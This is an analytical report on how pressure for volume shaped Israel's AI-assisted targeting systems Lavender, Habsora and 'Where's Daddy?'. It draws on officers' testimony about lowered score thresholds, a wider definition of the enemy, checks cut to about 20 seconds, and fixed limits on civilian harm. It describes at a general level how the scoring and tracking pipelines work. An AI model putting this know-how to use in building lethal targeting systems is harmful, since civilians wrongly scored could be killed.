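# Output Quotas and Pressure for Volume in Automated Target and Lead Generation

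## What does it mean to judge targets and leads by number?

Automated target and lead generation is the use of software to search intelligence or police data and propose people, places or events for attack, arrest or investigation. The best-known examples belong to the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). By most outside accounts, its Lavender system rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and its Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) picks out buildings and other structures. Police forces and domestic security agencies use comparable tools to pick out people.

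If a unit proposes 200 targets in a week, anyone can count them. Finding out how many were right takes time and access, and after an air strike the evidence may be buried under a building. So people tend to treat the number of targets or leads as a measure of their quality.

In this report, a target is a person, building or object that someone proposes or approves for attack. A lead is a name, address or event that one office passes to another for investigation, questioning or arrest. A strike cannot be undone, whereas investigators can drop a wrong lead after an interview, though an arrest may already have done harm. A nomination is the formal proposal of a target or lead, before approval.

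Even allies define "target" differently. The United States entered a reservation to *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, because NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group that a force can act on to create an effect. The American definition requires a target to perform a function for the adversary. Two staffs using these definitions could count different numbers of targets in the same town.

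### The path of a nomination

A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence Unit 8200, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the book treats frequently changing phones and being in a chat group with a known militant as signs of suspicion. Outsiders do not know which signs Lavender itself uses.

Intelligence units collect intercepted calls, satellite images, informants' reports and captured documents, and software turns this data into a score. Human Rights Watch thinks the method is probably "positive unlabeled learning", which a Unit 8200 officer described in a 2023 presentation about Lavender or a closely related system. Developers give an algorithm data on people the army already suspects and on a much larger group about whom nothing has been confirmed. The algorithm then looks for people in the larger group who resemble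 the suspects. The score therefore measures a person's resemblance to the suspects, before anyone has established anything that he did.

The next step is the threshold, the score above which the system's output counts as a nomination. Officers set it, according to the press reports that Human Rights Watch relies on. They set it once for a whole population, before anyone has opened this man's file.

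Vetting is the human checking of a nomination before action, and accounts of how it works for Lavender differ. The IDF (2024), in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing sources and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives. It says that an analyst must identify the target from the intelligence and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding. The Israeli magazine +972, relying on anonymous intelligence sources, reported much less checking. According to the summary in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence and mostly made sure that the target was male. The IDF's written procedure does not by itself refute the sources, because they were describing daily practice.

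If the man's nomination survives, a senior officer places it in the target bank, a stored list of approved or nearly approved targets, according to The New Zealand Herald. An operational commander, not the officer who identified the target, then decides whether to strike. IDF procedure requires the commander to weigh legal and humanitarian advice and an estimate of civilian harm for each strike separately. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", can alert operators when the man enters a given place, reportedly often his family's home, and an aircraft then attacks.

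American doctrine divides the path into more lists. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the services, a potential target begins as a "target development nomination" with its own electronic folder. Once analysts have filled the folder to a quality standard, the entry moves to a candidate list. A validation board or similar body checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Commanders of the air, land and sea components, among others, then choose which validated targets they want engaged in a given period (the manual also calls this "nomination"), and the joint force commander approves a final list in order of priority. The draft list may hold more targets than the force can engage, so the staff draw a "cut line" under those the force will most likely reach.

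Vetting in this manual is an optional check by the intelligence agencies on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Joint Chiefs say that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the targets with the highest risk of a mistake. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies doubt the intelligence. The argument for selective vetting is reasonable, but it depends on the fact that the capacity to check targets is limited. If a force doubles its nominations without adding checkers, it must either give each one less attention or let more of them through unvetted.

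None of these steps automatically produces a figure for precision, the share of nominations that are correct. If 90 out of 100 nominated men belong to the armed group, precision is 90 percent. Someone who only counts names cannot tell a list of 1,000 at 90 percent precision from one at 60 percent. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites +972's report that the army considered a misidentification rate of about 10 percent for Lavender tolerable. If that rate means the share of nominations that were wrong, precision was about 90 percent, but the figure depends on the reliability of the internal check behind it.

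### Quotas, published figures and pressure

A quota is a stated number of outputs that a unit must produce in a given period, such as fifty nominations a week. Somebody has to issue it, so there should be an order, a plan or a performance form that a court or a historian could find. Until such a document is found, the claim that a quota existed rests on witnesses' allegations.

Published productivity figures are much easier to find. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), on the American campaign against Iran, reports more than 11,000 targets struck in the first 29 days. This is good evidence that the command kept count and thought the total worth publicizing. It does little to show that any analyst had to reach a set number, because a command can add up its targets afterwards without having required a number in advance.

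Informal pressure leaves the fewest records, because a superior can ask every morning why the list is so short without anyone writing it down. The evidence is nearly always testimony, as it is for the claim that the Israeli army judged officers by how many targets they produced. Testimony from a few people rarely establishes whether one colonel behaved this way or a whole directorate did. Human Rights Watch lists pressure to generate many targets quickly among the conditions in which people rely too heavily on digital tools, but this is a general warning that isn't based on measurements of any particular unit. "Volume pressure" here means any demand or incentive for more output, with or without a stated number.

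### Five counts that do not convert

*Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, distinguishes three numbers that militaries release: targets hit, strikes, and munitions dropped. One strike often involves several munitions, and one target can take several strikes. Militaries follow no common standard for what they publish, and there is no agreed typical ratio for converting one number into another.

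Two more counts, targets nominated and targets approved, come earlier in the process. Armies seldom publish them together, although the gap between them would show how often reviewers reject a nominated target.

The definition of the unit being counted can vary. The UK Ministry of Defence (2015) explained that British and coalition figures for the war against the Islamic State group (ISIS) used different definitions of a strike. The British method counted a second strike when an aircraft attacked a target that had emerged during an operation and then used a different type of weapon on it. The coalition counted all attacks on a target within a single engagement as one strike, even if two Tornado jets dropped two bombs each. Under the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., Coalition Continue Strikes Against ISIS in Syria, Iraq*, a strike can be one weapon used against a lone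 vehicle or dozens used against a compound.

Israel's figures for its 2026 campaign against Iran, which it called Operation Roaring Lion, show how easily different counts can be confused. The IDF's *What Has Happened Since the Launch of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) gives more than 800 "strike sorties" for the first month, which the Jerusalem Post (2026) reported as 800 "airstrikes". The IDF's April summary, *Operation Roaring Lion* (2026), gives about 10,800 "strikes", while i24NEWS's *Over 18,000 bombs and 4,000 targets hit* uses the same number for "strike points", which seem to be separate places hit within the targets. The April figure is more than thirteen times the March figure, mostly because the unit changed.

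| Count | Israel in Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Targets nominated | No clear figure; the nearest is over 5,000 "new targets identified" since the June 2025 war (IDF) |
| Targets approved | No figure in these summaries |
| Targets struck | Over 4,000 in the first month (IDF); about 4,000 by the ceasefire (i24NEWS) |
| Strikes flown | Over 800 strike sorties in the first month (IDF); over 1,000 strike missions by the ceasefire (i24NEWS) |
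| Munitions dropped | About 16,000 in the first month (IDF); over 18,000 by the ceasefire (i24NEWS) |

The IDF lists the 5,000 identified targets under the heading of the first month, but it writes that the work began at the end of the June 2025 war, so the figure covers roughly nine months. It is also unclear whether "identified" means that an analyst had proposed these targets or that an officer had approved them.

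Dividing munitions by targets for the first month gives about four munitions per target. This average covers one air force against one country, and it would be a mistake to apply it to Gaza or Mosul. It also changed during the campaign. By the ceasefire, the munitions total had grown by about 2,000 while the rounded target figure had stayed the same, possibly because of repeat attacks or rounding. Flights are no better a guide. Central Command's fact sheet lists "11,000+" combat flights, the same figure as for targets, but the match doesn't establish that each flight struck one target. Only about 1,000 of Israel's 8,500 sorties were strike missions.

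### Ways to raise the number

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 about monetary policy, holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a goal. If a call centre rewards its staff for short calls, calls will be short, but partly because some agents hang up on callers.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) attributes the familiar wording of Goodhart's law to Strathern, in 1997. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal, and in particular on how often that gap is extreme. Their proof is about mathematical optimisation in general and involves no military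 data, but the distinction also applies to targeting. An example of the weak form is a surplus nomination that sits unread in a target bank and wastes an analyst's time, and an example of the strong form is one that leads a commander to bomb the wrong family.

A force that wants more targets can get better data, add staff, lower the threshold, widen its definition of the enemy, vet less, or raise the civilian-harm limit, the number of expected civilian deaths it may accept for one target without higher approval. The first five options raise the number of nominations, and the last raises the number of strikes. People choose among these options whatever software they use. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch made the same point about Israel's systems in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, where he said that how an army uses them is a matter of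 "human decisions".

Better data can preserve the standard of evidence and may even raise it. RUSI accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts combine intelligence and make more accurate decisions. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF told the Washington Post that its tools "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Human Rights Watch disputes this and finds that the tools use faulty data and inexact approximations. More data of that kind would lengthen the target list without making it more accurate.

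Adding trained staff also leaves the standard unchanged. The Israeli targeting directorate already has hundreds of soldiers and analysts, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. Software that saves their time has much the same effect, as long as they spend the saved time on checking. A former military leader quoted in The New Zealand Herald said that image recognition cut a week's work to 30 minutes. But according to GRIP (2025), Sariel complained of a "human bottleneck" in validating targets as well as in finding them. Speeding up validation, unlike speeding up the search, can easily mean vetting less.

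Lowering the threshold reduces the standard directly, since every added nomination has a weaker score than those already on the list, and how fast precision falls can be calculated. Cutting back on vetting reduces the standard less visibly, because the rule in the manual stays as strict as before while fewer people apply it.

Widening the definition of the enemy makes targets harder to judge. Fortune (2024), relaying +972, reported that Israel had earlier allowed assassinations only of people it had thoroughly assessed and found to be senior Hamas operatives, and that it went much further after the attack of 7 October 2023. The IDF's stated procedure treats any member of an organised armed group as a lawful target, so an analyst need not be any less sure about a foot soldier than about a commander, but has to establish membership rather than seniority. Junior members presumably leave less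 evidence than commanders, so reaching the same certainty would take more work per name, and there are many more names to check.

Raising the civilian-harm limit lets a commander strike targets that the old limit would have ruled out, but it doesn't improve or weaken the evidence against any of them. Nor does it affect whether the man with the changing phones is a militant. It does make mistakes more harmful, because when a nomination is wrong, more people can die beside a man who should never have been on the list.

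## Why did Israel build machines to produce targets?

In earlier wars, Israeli aircraft hit targets faster than analysts could find new ones. Analysts built up a bank of targets in peacetime, but the supply fell steeply once fighting broke out in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), describing Gaza conflicts over "the last decade or so", says this happened because the air force had hit most of the high-quality targets in the first days or because Hamas and Islamic Jihad had moved their people and weapons. That period includes the fifty-day war of 2014. RUSI writes that the bank lasted a few weeks.

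The evidence for the 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon is less direct. Arie Egozi, reporting from Tel Aviv during the war, described an air force working from a pre-set "bank" of targets. The prepared opening strike took 34 minutes, according to Ynet, and the war lasted more than a month. *The Bank Has Run Out of Targets*, Hvylya's Ukrainian summary of an article in The Economist, claims that the bank then ran out and treats the shortfall as a turning point in Israeli targeting.

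The air force was meanwhile learning to strike faster, which would use up any bank of targets sooner. According to Strategic Study India's *A Target Destruction Factory* (2015), it was already revising its doctrine when the 2014 war began, and afterwards it kept investing in the means to destroy targets at an "industrial rate".

An army could also respond to a shortage by striking less, unless it believes that strikes win wars. When Gabi Ashkenazi handed over as chief of staff to Benny Gantz in 2011, he gave him a "book of targets". Gur Laish, in *These Are Not the Targets*, an article in the army's own journal, took this gesture as a symbol of a school of thought in the IDF which held that hitting enough targets would bring victory. Laish had headed campaign planning in the air force, and he doubted it. (His title is a pun, since Hebrew uses the same word for targets and aims.)

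### People as the bottleneck

*The Human-Machine Team* (Brigadier General Y.S., 2021) argues for producing targets by machine. The pen name belongs to Yossi Sariel; the +972 article excerpted in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) traced it to the commander of Unit 8200.

By Sariel's count, Hezbollah had more than 100,000 rockets hidden in towns and villages. It fired over 4,000 in 2006, and he expected it to fire thousands a day in the next war. He argues that to win, an army must leave its enemy worse off each day than the day before, so it has to keep finding new targets. Preparing 80,000 targets in advance would take thousands of analysts years, and within weeks or months nobody would know which were still valid. Adding analysts once the war had started would not help, because they still could not produce enough targets per day.

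This is why he describes a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. He proposes a "targets machine" in which people and software work as a team, drawing on all the army's data and sensors. He imagines 80,000 targets ready before the war and 1,500 new ones every day during it. He also wants the army to know at each moment whether fighters are manning a launcher and whether it can strike the launcher without harming civilians.

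The argument about locating targets is a good one, because launchers move and a nomination from this morning may well be more accurate than one from last year. The argument about approval is much weaker. At 1,500 targets a day, somebody would have to approve about one a minute around the clock. Sariel insists that the decisions would be "mutual" and that the team would help to monitor ethical issues. But if approval is a bottleneck, an officer who rejects half the targets holds up production just as much as one who is slow.

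### The targets centre and Habsora

Aviv Kochavi ordered the creation of a targeting directorate when he became chief of staff in 2019. Its centre opened that March and gave priority to Gaza, according to IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019). Kochavi later said it had needed almost no new sensors, because it connected the existing ones to artificial intelligence. But military intelligence moved its data onto a single platform and disbanded some units that were ineffective or resisted the change, according to *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) by JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes US-Israeli military ties.

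*Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that Unit 8200 developed Habsora, which won an innovation award in 2020. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that Habsora is the last in a chain of programs. The earlier ones gather and classify intelligence, and Habsora then recommends a target to an analyst. The intelligence includes drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and records of how individuals and crowds move. Blaise Misztal of JINSA says seismic sensors probably contribute too. The target is typically a launcher or a command post, though Mimran says it can also be an individual fighter.

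According to RUSI, the army says it aims for a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and a human analyst's. A match is much stronger evidence that the recommendation is right if the analyst studies the intelligence before seeing the machine's answer, because an analyst who sees the answer first may just go along with it. RUSI points out that the army does not explain what happens when the two disagree.

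RUSI analyst Noah Sylvia also doubts that Habsora produces finished targets. He thinks it more likely that the software marks places that deserve attention and people then build the targets. If he is right, a count of Habsora's outputs measures how many places it marked for a closer look rather than how many targets it nominated.

### Fifty a year, a hundred a day

Kochavi described the directorate's success by how quickly it produced targets. In late 2022, he said that the army now identified a year's worth of targets in "a month or two", according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022). In 2023, after leaving office, he told Ynet (*IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*) that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 campaign the "machine" generated 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. He also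 said that a senior general had once told him artificial intelligence doesn't win wars, and that he challenged the general about this after the campaign.

Officials gave more figures after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Some appear in Ynet's *Seek and destroy*, from about early November, and others in the IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024).

| When stated | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
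| Late 2022 (JNS) | A year's output in a month or two | Targets identified |
| Mid-2023 (Ynet) | 50 a year, then 100 a day in May 2021 | Targets generated in Gaza |
| 2 November 2023 (The Jerusalem Post) | 10 per ten days before 2019, about 100 since | Targets found and approved |
| 2 November 2023 (The Jerusalem Post) | Over 11,000 since 7 October | Targets struck in Gaza |
| Early November 2023 (Ynet) | About 150 a day | Targets the directorate produced |
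| December 2023 (Brumfiel) | Over 22,000 since 7 October | Targets struck in Gaza |
| 2 April 2024 (IDF) | About 32,000 | Targets struck from the air in Gaza |
| 2 April 2024 (IDF) | Over 3,600 | Targets the centre marked during the war |

A year's output in a month or two is a six- to twelvefold increase, which fits the Post's tenfold figure. Going from 50 a year to 100 a day is a more than 700-fold increase. Part of this larger increase came from the war itself, because the ratio compares an ordinary year with days of war, when fighters give away their positions by firing rockets. JINSA writes that aircraft and tanks collected this kind of information during the 2021 fighting, and that the army used it to generate several hundred targets within days after exhausting much of its prepared list.

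Other accounts describe a smaller role for Habsora in 2021. According to press reports that Brumfiel cites, about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel said it struck came from the system. Kochavi's figures of 100 targets a day, half of them attacked, would give 550 over the eleven days. He may have meant the output of the whole directorate, or only its best days. Mimran estimated that Habsora and its related programs produced around 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, compared with 50 to 100 in 300 days for a group of 20 officers.

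The wartime figures are harder to reconcile. At 150 targets a day, the directorate would have produced more than 26,000 by 2 April 2024, but the IDF credits its centre with marking just over 3,600, or about 20 a day. Perhaps "produced" includes old entries that analysts checked again, or targets that other units found, but neither page includes an explanation. The headline of *Seek and destroy* also describes 12,000 targets as identified by the army, while its text describes them as struck.

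The machinery worked by the army's own standard. When the target bank ran low again after October 2023, Habsora refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue uninterrupted, according to a Washington Post report carried by The New Zealand Herald. JINSA defends a large supply of targets on humanitarian grounds. It argues that in 2021 the army hit at least as many targets in 11 days as it had in 50 days in 2014, and that better intelligence and a shorter campaign reduced the overall damage. About nine months into the war that began in October 2023, RUSI judged that the army had used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

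The extra capacity also changed who and what was worth looking for. The Post gives the example of a vague report placing a low-level Hamas member near a small "green and orange wall", which nobody would have followed up before 2019 but analysts could now pursue. In Lebanon, the target bank grew from hundreds to thousands by spring 2023. Kochavi had already spoken of thousands there in June 2022, and his definition of a target was broad enough to produce a long list. Israel Hayom's *Israel will use overwhelming force in next war with Hezbollah* (2022) quotes him including a house near a missile, and electricity connected to missiles, among the things the army would hit.

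These totals are poor measures of military effect. The army believed that it had destroyed Hamas's tunnel network from the air in 2021, but by November 2023 Hamas had repaired the damaged tunnels and was using them again, Ynet reported. Kochavi sometimes cited results as well as output. In a speech in late 2022, less than a year before Hamas attacked Israel, he said that Hamas was "not even thinking of responding" to Israeli attacks, JNS reported.

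### The missing record of rejected targets

JINSA's review of the 2021 campaign is admiring, which makes its one technical criticism more credible. The army had plenty of examples of targets to train its algorithms on, but it lacked examples of things that were not targets, because nobody had kept records of the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected.

A model can still learn something without records of the buildings analysts rejected. Developers can use ordinary buildings as a contrast, and the model will learn that a command post differs from a typical block of flats. But to learn the harder distinctions, it needs examples of buildings that looked like targets and were ruled out. A building with a large antenna and a generator that armed men visit at night might be a command post or a clinic with its own radio. An analyst who once ruled out such a clinic knew which details distinguished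 it, but if his decision isn't on file, the model may score the clinic as high as a command post.

The gap also makes the mistake harder to notice. With a record of rejections, the army could have calculated how often its analysts turned down a proposal, and whether that rate changed as output rose. A system trained without examples of rejected targets will tend to propose too many, and if commanders judge it by how many it proposes, the excess will look like good performance.

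JINSA describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms got better at finding targets as more data came in. That improvement depends on which data developers use for retraining. If they retrain a model on its approved nominations and discard the rejected ones, any clinic mistakenly approved as a command post becomes another training example of a command post.

Sariel's own book contains a warning about this. He bases his model of teamwork on a Talmudic story about Rabbi Yohanan, whose study partner answered every idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong. After the partner died, a brilliant student replaced him and offered 24 reasons why the rabbi was right, and the rabbi despaired because he learned nothing new. In 2021 the army had kept examples of what its analysts judged to be targets but discarded the examples they had rejected, which it needed to train a system to object as the partner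 did. Misztal told Brumfiel in December 2023 that he hoped the army had since fixed the problem, which suggests that he did not know whether it had.

### The target bank for Iran

In 2026, Israel still promoted the growth of its target list, and it now used the list's length to persuade an ally. On 8 March, during the joint campaign with the United States, Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* reported that the number of possible targets had grown by "hundreds of percent" since the war of June 2025. According to its unnamed military source, the head of military intelligence had shown American agencies an "unprecedented scope of targets" before the campaign, which gave them confidence that Israel could carry it out. Hvylya, again relaying The Economist, mentions thousands of Iranian targets, each with a matching munition.

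Some of the growth reflects real work, because Iran had moved headquarters, missiles and senior officials since June and analysts had to find them again. But the source also said that the army had added whole categories, such as regime and internal security targets, that "didn't interest us" in 2025. Adding categories can expand a list by hundreds of percent without analysts getting any better at finding missiles. The source acknowledged that many people ask what the strikes achieve when most of the targets are buildings, and answered that the strikes disrupt the Iranian system and force it to rebuild instead of fight. Ynet does not report the bank's starting size or how many proposals analysts rejected.

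## What do officers say about pressure for targets in Gaza?

Someone who worked in Israel's targeting directorate told the journalist Yuval Abraham that its staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Abraham published the remark on 30 November 2023 in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. He spoke to seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, some from military intelligence and some from the air force, and named none of them.

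The same person said that the staff worked from a checklist, as in a factory, and had no time to look deeply into a target. Nobody has described volume pressure inside the directorate more directly, but the evidence is thin. The source was reporting how the staff saw their position, and did not mention a required number of targets, a superior who set one, or a penalty for falling short. It is also unclear whether the remark is about the war that had begun eight weeks earlier or about the directorate's ordinary work since 2019.

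Another source in the investigation, a former intelligence officer, said that the emphasis was on quantity rather than quality, and that a person looks at each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. A different source said that officers sometimes approved fire on a location they knew only roughly from phone signals, because narrowing it down would have taken more work. A veteran of earlier campaigns recalled instructions to look for high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas. Such a building adds one target to a daily total, the same as a rocket launcher. Of the 2,687 targets that the army said it bombed in the first five days of the war, 1,329 were "power targets", its term for high-rises and public buildings.

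The pace of the bombing gave commanders a reason to ask for more targets. By 10 November the army had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. According to +972 Magazine's sources, attacking 100 to 200 a day had been enough to exhaust the worthwhile targets in 2014 and 2021. The 100 new targets a day that Kochavi had claimed for the directorate in 2021 would have covered only about a quarter of the new daily total. The rest presumably came from the old target bank and units in the field.

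The army answered in general terms that it attacks military targets and follows international law. In the reply Abraham printed, it did not address how it judges its analysts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The army and its critics disagree about how carefully anyone examined each target.

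### How Lavender supplied the names

Abraham's second investigation, again for +972 and Local Call, appeared on 3 April 2024. It relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war and worked directly with AI tools for producing targets. He refers to some by a letter, and much of the most important testimony comes from B., a senior officer who used Lavender.

After the army decided that the air force could bomb any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, not only senior commanders, it lacked names. B. explained that nobody had routinely tracked the junior members.

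Lavender filled the gap by scoring almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. B. said that the list held about 37,000 people at its longest, and that its length kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative.

At first, officers used Lavender's scores only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90 percent of them correct, and the army then approved the list for general use. The officers said that from then on they had to treat a Lavender nomination much like an order and were not required to look at the intelligence behind it.

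A sample of several hundred is large enough for this purpose, since with 300 names chance would typically shift the result by no more than three or four percentage points. But nobody outside the army knows what the checkers counted as correct. The Lavender investigation describes the 90 percent in one passage as people the system had rightly identified as affiliated with Hamas, and the remaining 10 percent in another as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a ministry clerk might count as "affiliated" without ever having belonged to the military wing. If the checkers accepted affiliation, the share of actual militants may have been well below 90 percent.

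The length of the list is another reason to doubt that 90 percent of its names were correct. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names had been right, Lavender would have found about 33,300 militants. Islamic Jihad's members would explain part of the excess, but the system would still have had to find nearly every militant in the territory, including the junior ones Israel had never tracked. More likely, the longest list was less accurate than the sample or used a broader definition of Hamas. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* multiplies 37,000 by 10 percent to get 3,700 mistakes, which is unsafe because a sample taken at one threshold does not describe the list at another.

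The IDF disputes this account. In its reply, which the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it began by calling some of the claims "baseless in fact". It denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" and said that analysts must examine targets independently.

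A recorded lecture makes the army's denial about prediction hard to accept. In 2023 "Col. Yoav", the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, spoke at Tel Aviv University about a system that the army first used in May 2021. Abraham obtained the footage and the slides. The system rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," Yoav said. He added that people make the final decisions, which agrees with the army's position. But rating someone's similarity to known militants is predicting whether he is one, in the ordinary sense of the word. The denial could still be true if Yoav's system was separate from Lavender and the army had stopped using it, or if the spokesman meant a final verdict when he wrote "predict".

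Three more people described Lavender to The Washington Post as a scoring system. The newspaper's investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin and a colleague, 2024, republished in The New Zealand Herald), drew on internal documents and accounts from more than a dozen people.

### A lower bar and a wider definition

B. said that on days when officers had no targets with a high enough score, they attacked at a lower threshold because they were under constant pressure to bring more targets. He said "they really shouted at us" but did not identify who shouted.

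Lowering the score threshold immediately produces more nominations. If officers have been acting on scores of 80 and above and now accept 70, everyone who scores between 70 and 79 is nominated, although nobody has learned anything new about them.

C., another officer, remembered no shortage. If a strike fell through, C. said, you went on to the next target, because another 36,000 people were waiting. Perhaps the two officers were describing different weeks. Or perhaps C. was counting everyone on the list, while B. was counting only the men the air force could hit that day because they were at home, in a suitable building, with few enough civilians around them. If so, the army was short of opportunities to strike. Lowering the threshold would also ease that shortage, though crudely, since a longer list has more people at home on any given evening.

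The army did not discuss thresholds in its reply. According to the army, being in the database is not enough to make a person a target, which would mean that thresholds could not matter much.

B. also said that the army at times used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and that Lavender then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. He thought it a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped Hamas govern but did not really endanger soldiers. He was complaining about inefficiency and defended the system in other respects, so he is unlikely to have invented this to make the army look cruel.

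A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in the training data. Including them changes what the system looks for in everyone, whereas a broader definition only adds particular people to the list. Civil defence workers might, for example, make many calls at night to ambulance crews and municipal offices. If Lavender learned that this pattern was typical of Hamas, it would raise the scores of other civilians with similar phone records. If officers later returned to a strict definition, the error would remain until someone retrained the system.

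The IDF replied that it considers people lawful targets only if they belong to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or directly take part in hostilities, and that this policy did not change during the war. A policeman or rescue worker does not meet that test merely by doing his job. If B. is right, the army was breaking its own rule as well as the law as its critics read it.

### Twenty seconds for each man

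B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender had marked and checked dozens a day. He checked that the person was male, usually by listening to a voice. A woman's voice meant the system had made a mistake, because the armed wings have no women. If the person was a man, the target went forward for bombing, subject to an estimate of civilian harm.

The check can only catch mistakes that involve women. Suppose that 10 out of 100 nominations are wrong and five of those are women. The officer removes the five women, and five wrongly identified men remain among the other 95. In practice he would probably catch fewer mistakes, because, according to B., most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a Hamas member had given to a son, brother or other man.

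Lack of time does not fully explain why the checks were so brief. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. According to the Post report in The New Zealand Herald, about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" around the clock in the early days of the war. If they had divided all 37,000 names among themselves and spent ten minutes on each, the work would have taken each soldier about 21 hours. They had other work, and ten minutes is far too short to build a case against anyone, but it is thirty times as long as B. spent on each check. The army, or at least B.'s unit, seems to have decided that junior militants were not worth more of an officer's time. B. gave a similar account, saying that the officers did fuller checks at first and dropped them once they believed that the system was usually right.

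The Post found that vetting times varied more, from three minutes to five hours, so even the quickest of these checks took nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. But two people said that at the start of the war the army reduced the number of pieces of intelligence from human sources that analysts needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that poorly trained personnel in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation, and another person said that at certain times it was enough for the target to be male. One source thought it acceptable in wartime to cut the work in half, but he objected that they "sometimes cut all the work". The 20 seconds are therefore best understood as one officer's routine for junior targets, and may not have been the norm across the army.

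The army responds that its written procedure requires an analyst to examine every target independently. But the officers described a shortcut that the army had authorised, not soldiers ignoring the rules. The IDF's fuller statement of June 2024 refers to the regulations "in force" but does not say whether anyone had relaxed them in October 2023. A change from two confirming sources to one should have produced a written instruction, and publishing it would settle much of the argument.

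The army also points out that a commander makes the final decision. But former officials told the Post that the intelligence reports for senior commanders did not distinguish between an algorithm's findings and a person's. A commander who cannot tell them apart has no particular reason to send the algorithm's findings back for review.

### Adding 1,200 names because attacks had slowed

After an officer approved a name, the air force still had to find the man. Officers entered names into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?", which followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them went home. The sources said bombs sometimes hit houses the target had already left, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was still inside.

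According to the Lavender investigation, the programs listed several thousand people in the first two weeks: members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said that a few weeks later officers had added everyone Lavender had marked, including some minors.

One source said he added about 1,200 people on a single day, "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had gone down. This made sense to him at the time, but he later thought it was a serious decision for someone at his level to have made.

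By his own account, he had no order and no quota. He saw a number falling and did what he could to raise it. If he is typical, historians who look only for a written quota will miss much of the pressure that officers responded to. His testimony deserves more weight than most of the other testimony because he was describing something he had done himself and was not proud of. It does not establish how many of the 1,200 died, or whether the evidence against them was weaker than the evidence against people already in the system.

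The IDF told the Guardian that it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It did not mention "Where's Daddy?" by name. The IDF and the officer could both be telling the truth, because the IDF denied having a policy and the officer said that decisions like his did not come from high up.

### How a fixed limit saved time

To approve a strike, somebody must also decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, which properly means weighing it against the importance of the individual target. The officers said that for junior militants the army replaced this judgement with a fixed limit on civilian harm. One source put the limit at 20 civilians in the first weeks, and another put it at 15.

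A source in the November 2023 investigation explained how such limits work. Each target file contains an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. When the general order is "Collateral Damage 5", officers may strike any target whose file shows five or fewer expected civilian deaths. A whole target bank can be sorted this way in moments, and changing the number makes hundreds of files available or unavailable at once.

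B. said the limit went up and down. When it fell from 15 to five, attacks became very difficult, because a family at home was usually enough to rule out a strike. Then the army raised the limit again. His unit evidently saw a lower limit as a loss of output.

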